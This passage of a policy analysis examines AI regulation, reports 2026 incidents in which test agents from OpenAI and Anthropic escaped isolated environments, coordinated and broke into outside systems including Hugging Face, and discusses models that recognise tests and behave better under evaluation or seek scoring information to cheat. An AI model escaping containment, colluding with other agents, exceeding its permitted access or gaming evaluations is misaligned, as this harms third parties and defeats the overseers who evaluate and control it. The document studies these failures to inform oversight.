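The argument has lasted partly because developers keep the relevant numbers secret. To resolve it, researchers would need training compute figures for each model from several companies, counted by one method and split into pre-training, reinforcement learning and the generation of training text. They would also need each model's results on the same tests of cyber, biological and autonomous abilities, run with safeguards off and the same inference budget. They would have to include small and open-weight models, because studying only the largest ones can't show which dangerous models fall below a threshold.

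They could then take the models released in one half-year and count how many dangerous ones fall below 10^26 and 10^25, and how many harmless ones fall above each. If nearly all the dangerous models were above 10^25, the lower threshold would be a reasonable filter for now. If models trained with 5 × 10^24 did as well on the cyber tests as models trained with twenty times the compute, no compute threshold would be justified for that risk. Repeating the study every six months would also measure the efficiency rate directly, and might show that it differs between hacking and biology.

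Some of this work has begun. METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026, including how much compute it used for different kinds of training, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's summary. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. A regulator could collect the same figures confidentially from every large developer and publish only the number of models above and below a threshold.

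## Have regulators been able to see problems and act in time?

A threshold determines which companies have legal duties, but those duties protect people only if some authority learns of a danger early enough to respond. Regulators faced a hard test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' computers. California's SB 53 was then about half a year old, and the European Commission was only just gaining its enforcement powers.

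### The Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) explains that the models had weaker safeguards than usual because the test was meant to take place in isolation. The models found a previously unknown flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

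OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for secret information to cheat on the test. METR investigated independently and published its findings on 26 August. It judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked rather than steal the answers. METR also reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

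The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report, METR's investigation and press accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | An agent gets out of the test environment |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected an intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
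| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 2 August | The European Commission gains its enforcement powers |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish detailed reports |
| September | California's attorney general announces an investigation |
| October | The Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic about escaped agents |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems before OpenAI, the developer, or any regulator noticed it. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to conclude that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, and other customers' models and datasets were unaffected, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

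Faster reporting rules would have changed little. SB 53's deadline starts from "discovering" a critical incident, in the wording reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, and the deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice also start only when a company learns of one. OpenAI went public one day after it identified its agents. The delay came between 9 and 20 July, when OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done, so no reporting deadline had started.

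### Four months of EU enforcement

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the powers that took effect on 2 August. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, require access to a model and evaluate it, order corrective measures, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. If the attack had happened a month later, the Commission could have used all of these powers as soon as it learned of the attack.

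The office is small for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes slightly different figures from a Commission official: 38 of the office's 145 staff are in the AI safety team and 34 are in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 budget. Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 165 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028 would mean more than four models for each of the 36 evaluators. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

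Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that early requests covered how companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. She called a meeting of the EU's scientific panel on 9 October. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the escaped agents that month, and on 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

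ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen explained the extra questions by saying the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, had complained in the summer that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

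The AI Office now has three other sources of information: complaints from the public, complaints from companies about the providers of models they build on, and confidential reports of problems from people who work with a provider. These sources could reveal an incident that a developer failed to notice or chose not to report, but none of them lets officials observe a test while it is running.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers what happened. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some legal experts think this exemption covers the incidents. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and that the Hugging Face attack was such a case.

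The companies' best argument is that the exemption was written for internal tests. This argument is stronger for OpenAI's unreleased prototype than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which Stan describes as a flagship model. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI had continuing duties for it. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* points out that Article 55 also requires providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development. A court may have to decide how these provisions fit together.

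The Commission had received both companies' replies by 24 November. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, unnamed people familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings in December, or in January if the decision was delayed. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It had not found a breach or imposed a fine.

A formal case opened in December would come about five months after the attack. That isn't slow for a regulator that must gather evidence that will hold up in court, and the requests may have made the companies more careful in the meantime, but it is far too slow to contain an agent. The Commission also has to consider the risk of US retaliation, since President Trump has threatened the EU over its treatment of American technology companies.

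The Act relies largely on national authorities to enforce its rules on how people use AI, and they are further behind. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would be their single contact point for market supervision, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so.

### California's first year under SB 53

One aim of SB 53 is that officials should be "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks" (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). By that standard, the law failed its first big test. Pho reports that the state did not consider the Hugging Face attack serious enough to be reportable. Mission Local, the San Francisco site that published Pho's article, reports that the law also did not cover later cases in which models from Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems.

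The public broadcaster KQED gave two reasons in July. The attack had not killed or injured anyone or caused catastrophic harm, and SB 53 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The second reason is open to argument, because the exclusion is for tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill. But even if a lawyer won that point, they would still have to show that the agents' deception had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

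Even when an incident qualifies for reporting, the public learns little. People cannot obtain the contents of the reports through public records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The state shares them with legislators and the governor, sometimes after removing what companies call trade secrets. Confidentiality can encourage companies to be candid and keep attackers from learning the details of security holes, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how many reports the state has received or what it did with them.

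Officials receive regular but slow information about models that companies use internally. Large developers must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The agents attacked Hugging Face for three days, so a quarterly summary could have described that kind of risk in advance only if OpenAI had already recognised it.

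SB 53 has had more effect on what companies publish, because large developers must now publish safety frameworks. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that this produces only "disclosure of intentions", because nobody has to verify compliance or demonstrate that the safeguards work. That study examined the text of the law, not the companies' conduct. The Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues is a guide to implementing the law, and not a study of conduct either. It finds the law's structure sensible but recommends that California obtain fuller information about serious incidents.

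Legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53. These audits would have started only in 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, so they would not have helped in July 2026.

An investigation by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, uncovered many incidents that OpenAI had not made public, though he said the company had failed to give details of dozens of them, according to Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. The power to demand answers produced information that SB 53's reporting duty did not, but only after the state had begun investigating an attack that was already public knowledge.

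Almost everyone involved now wants broader reporting. According to CalMatters, Newsom's September order asked for recommendations on including "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The Governor of California's announcement of the November recommendations, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent escapes from test environments and proposes expanding incident reporting.

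On 22 August, OpenAI proposed requiring monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The monitoring would look for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would address the delay between 9 and 20 July, which a shorter deadline would not. But the wording is narrow and might not cover an agent that defaced a website without touching confidential data, or one that evaded controls inside OpenAI's own systems.

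The legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws doubt that government can keep up on its own. In September they asked developers to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of AI development, with outside verification, because progress was "likely to exceed the current speed of government action", according to KTVU. They said the agreement should supplement laws, not replace them.

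### How each approach would have handled the attack

The table lists what each of the main approaches to regulation could have done about Hugging Face. Entries marked "inference" are judgements about rules that did not exist or did not apply at the time.

| Approach | Would it have applied? | Would it have given a warning? | Could anyone have intervened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Disputed in the EU; the state said the attack fell below California's bar for reporting | Probably not, since neither law gives officials a live view of tests (inference) | Not in July; the Commission's powers began on 2 August |
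| Hardware oversight | Yes, if it covered the chips running the test (inference) | Probably not, because a security test would look like other computing (inference) | A cloud provider could cut off rented chips, but someone would first have to tell it what they were doing (inference) |
| Outside evaluators | California did not require any | Possibly, if they had inspected the test environment or watched the logs (inference) | Only if they could stop a test or alert somebody who could (inference) |
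| Data rules | Barely; hacking skill comes largely from ordinary programming data (inference) | No (inference) | No (inference) |
| Sector and general law | Yes; California sued under general law, and no sector regulator had charge of the test | No | Only afterwards; a court could order OpenAI to change its practices |
| Cap or halt | Perhaps; MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would probably have prevented the training of both models if it had come early enough (inference) | No (inference) | Yes, by preventing the models from existing; a slower pace alone would not have stopped the test (inference) |

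Evaluators give the best warning, but only if they examine how a company runs its tests as well as what its models can do. An evaluator with access to the logs in July could have asked why supposedly isolated agents were exchanging thousands of messages, while one who received the finished model in August would have been too late. Even with the logs, an evaluator might still not have noticed the problem in time, since OpenAI's own staff had the same access and missed it.

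Outside evaluators can also cause the problem. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations after a misconfiguration at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, gave the models real internet access. In a speech to the scientific panel, Virkkunen listed independent evaluators among the organisations that had lost control of agents. A law that requires more outside testing would therefore need to set security standards for the testers too.

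A strict cap could have prevented the attack, but only by blocking nearly all recent models, dangerous or not. Someone who opposes such a cap can still support a much narrower rule requiring developers to isolate dangerous tests properly and monitor them while they run. None of the six approaches depends on this rule, although several could include it. OpenAI itself adopted similar measures, promising more isolated test environments after what it called a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

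In April, three months before the Hugging Face attack, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from an isolated system and send a message back, KQED reports. It succeeded, then also reached the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked it to do. A regulator who knew of that result could have asked every large developer to check its test environments before the attack.

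### A late disclosure and a quick suspension

The Hugging Face intrusion was in some ways an easy case for regulators, because the victim was a technology company that could detect it and was willing to announce it. In May, agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, the public learned of OpenAI's connection about four months later, on 4 September, and only because Reuters reported it. The owner of a small website may not know that an AI agent was responsible, or which company to contact.

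Anthropic's incidents show that a developer can take a long time to notice a problem. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs and found the three break-ins. It announced them on 30 July, but the evaluations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic deserves some credit for looking and publishing what it found, but it might never have looked if OpenAI's agents had attacked a target with weaker security.

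The American government moved much faster in June, when nobody had reported an attack of this kind. Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June because of export-control restrictions. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

The suspension shows that a government can stop the use of a frontier model at short notice without a compute threshold, a licensing system or a special AI law. Whether the government was right to do so is less clear, because the restrictions could have been lifted after 18 days either because Anthropic had fixed a serious problem or because there had never been one. Officials who use such a power can answer that question only by publishing at least a summary of their evidence once the urgency has passed.

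Export-control law would probably have been less useful in July, because it controls who may receive a technology and the Hugging Face agents were running inside OpenAI. Officials would first have needed to know about the test, and then to find a legal basis for stopping work that involved no customer. The June case suggests that governments can act quickly when a company announces a model and they already have power over its release, but neither condition was met in the case of the German website.

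### Why tests can mislead regulators

Most of these regimes rely on tests to tell officials which models are dangerous. A test can go wrong because the model notices it. Test tasks often contain clues, such as invented company names or situations that seem too convenient, and Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly tell tests from real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but only 1% of those it recognises as tests, and that it recognises 80% of tests. The measured rate is

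0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

which is less than a third of the real one. A regulator who sees a newer model score 1.5% might conclude that it is safer, when it has only become better at recognising tests.

The opposite confusion may be just as dangerous, because a model that mistakes a real computer for part of an exercise has no reason to avoid attacking it. This is one possible explanation for the Anthropic break-ins, since the models were supposed to be in a simulation.

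Rare behaviour is difficult to find even when the model suspects nothing. If a model does something with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Anthropic found three incidents in about 140,000 runs. At that rate, an evaluator doing 1,000 runs would have about a 2% chance of seeing at least one, and would need about 140,000 runs for a 95% chance. A model in public use may perform that many tasks within minutes.

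The calculation oversimplifies by assuming that every run carries the same risk. The break-ins could happen only where a configuration error had left a connection to the internet. In a correctly isolated environment, a million runs would have produced no break-ins, and the evaluator would have learned nothing about what the model would do with a connection.

The number of agents is one of those conditions. Evaluators commonly test one agent at a time because it is cheaper and the results are easier to interpret. But about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and they shared information with each other. Evaluators might learn little about the whole group from a clean result for one agent.

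Sets of test tasks also become too easy. If the hardest task takes an expert one day, a model that can handle day-long tasks and one that can handle month-long tasks will both score close to 100%. With 50 tasks, chance will typically raise or lower the score of a model that succeeds 95% of the time by about three points, so one set of results can't reliably distinguish it from a model that succeeds 98% of the time. The second model fails less than half as often, which could determine whether an attack that requires many steps succeeds.

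Regulators usually want tests to rule out danger. An easy test can show some of what a model can do, but it can't rule out that the model is capable of much more. Harder tasks take experts months to write, and a developer may release several models in that time.

Models can also cheat. The agents in the July evaluation sought information about the test, so their scores would have measured their success at cheating as well as their hacking skill. Evaluators can detect this by reading the logs, but 70,000 messages are more than a small team can read carefully. They would have to rely on software, probably another AI model, to select which messages to read.

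More realistic tests are also riskier. To find the limits of a model's hacking ability, evaluators have to reduce its safeguards and give it real tools, which makes an escape more harmful. This is a reason to regulate test security rather than stop testing, because without the July evaluation, OpenAI might have learned what its models could do only after customers had them.

### The record that would show a regime works

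A year without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that regulators were acting in time. If the chance of one were 1% a year, 99 years out of 100 would pass without one even if regulators did nothing. Smaller incidents are more informative because there are enough of them to count.

Regulators could start by recording who discovered each incident and how long it took. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim noticed first, and OpenAI identified its own agents 11 days after the first escape. If a monitoring duty worked, developers would eventually find their own agents' escapes, usually within hours. If outsiders kept finding them first, the duty would be failing, even if companies filed their reports promptly.

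Incidents that officials never hear about are harder to count. California's complaint against OpenAI gives a rough idea, since the company had made public at most about a third of the incidents it described to investigators. A regulator could estimate the missing share without an investigation by comparing two separate sources, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose companies report 40 incidents, victims and security firms report 20, and ten appear on both lists. Companies have then reported half of the incidents that outsiders know about. If they report half of all incidents, there were about 80, and 30 of them appear on neither list.

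That estimate would probably be too low, because conspicuous attacks are likely to appear on both lists. But it would give legislators a number to track from year to year, which they don't have now. The definition of an incident would also need to include near misses, since a list limited to deaths and billion-dollar losses would be almost empty.

A good record would also show whether, after one developer's agents escaped, the regulator warned other developers and they found the same weakness before an agent exploited it. Anthropic's review in July is an example of this working without a regulator. Once its powers took effect, the AI Office could have required every provider of a systemic-risk model to do the same search. It took a step in that direction three months later, in November, when it asked about the number of incidents.

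Finally, the record should include interventions that turned out to be mistaken. A regulator that never suspends a harmless model may be waiting too long, and one that often does will lose the cooperation of the companies that supply most of its information. Outsiders would need to see the reasons for each suspension order, the evidence available at the time and the results of later tests. They could then judge a case like the June suspension by its results rather than their opinion of the government that ordered it.
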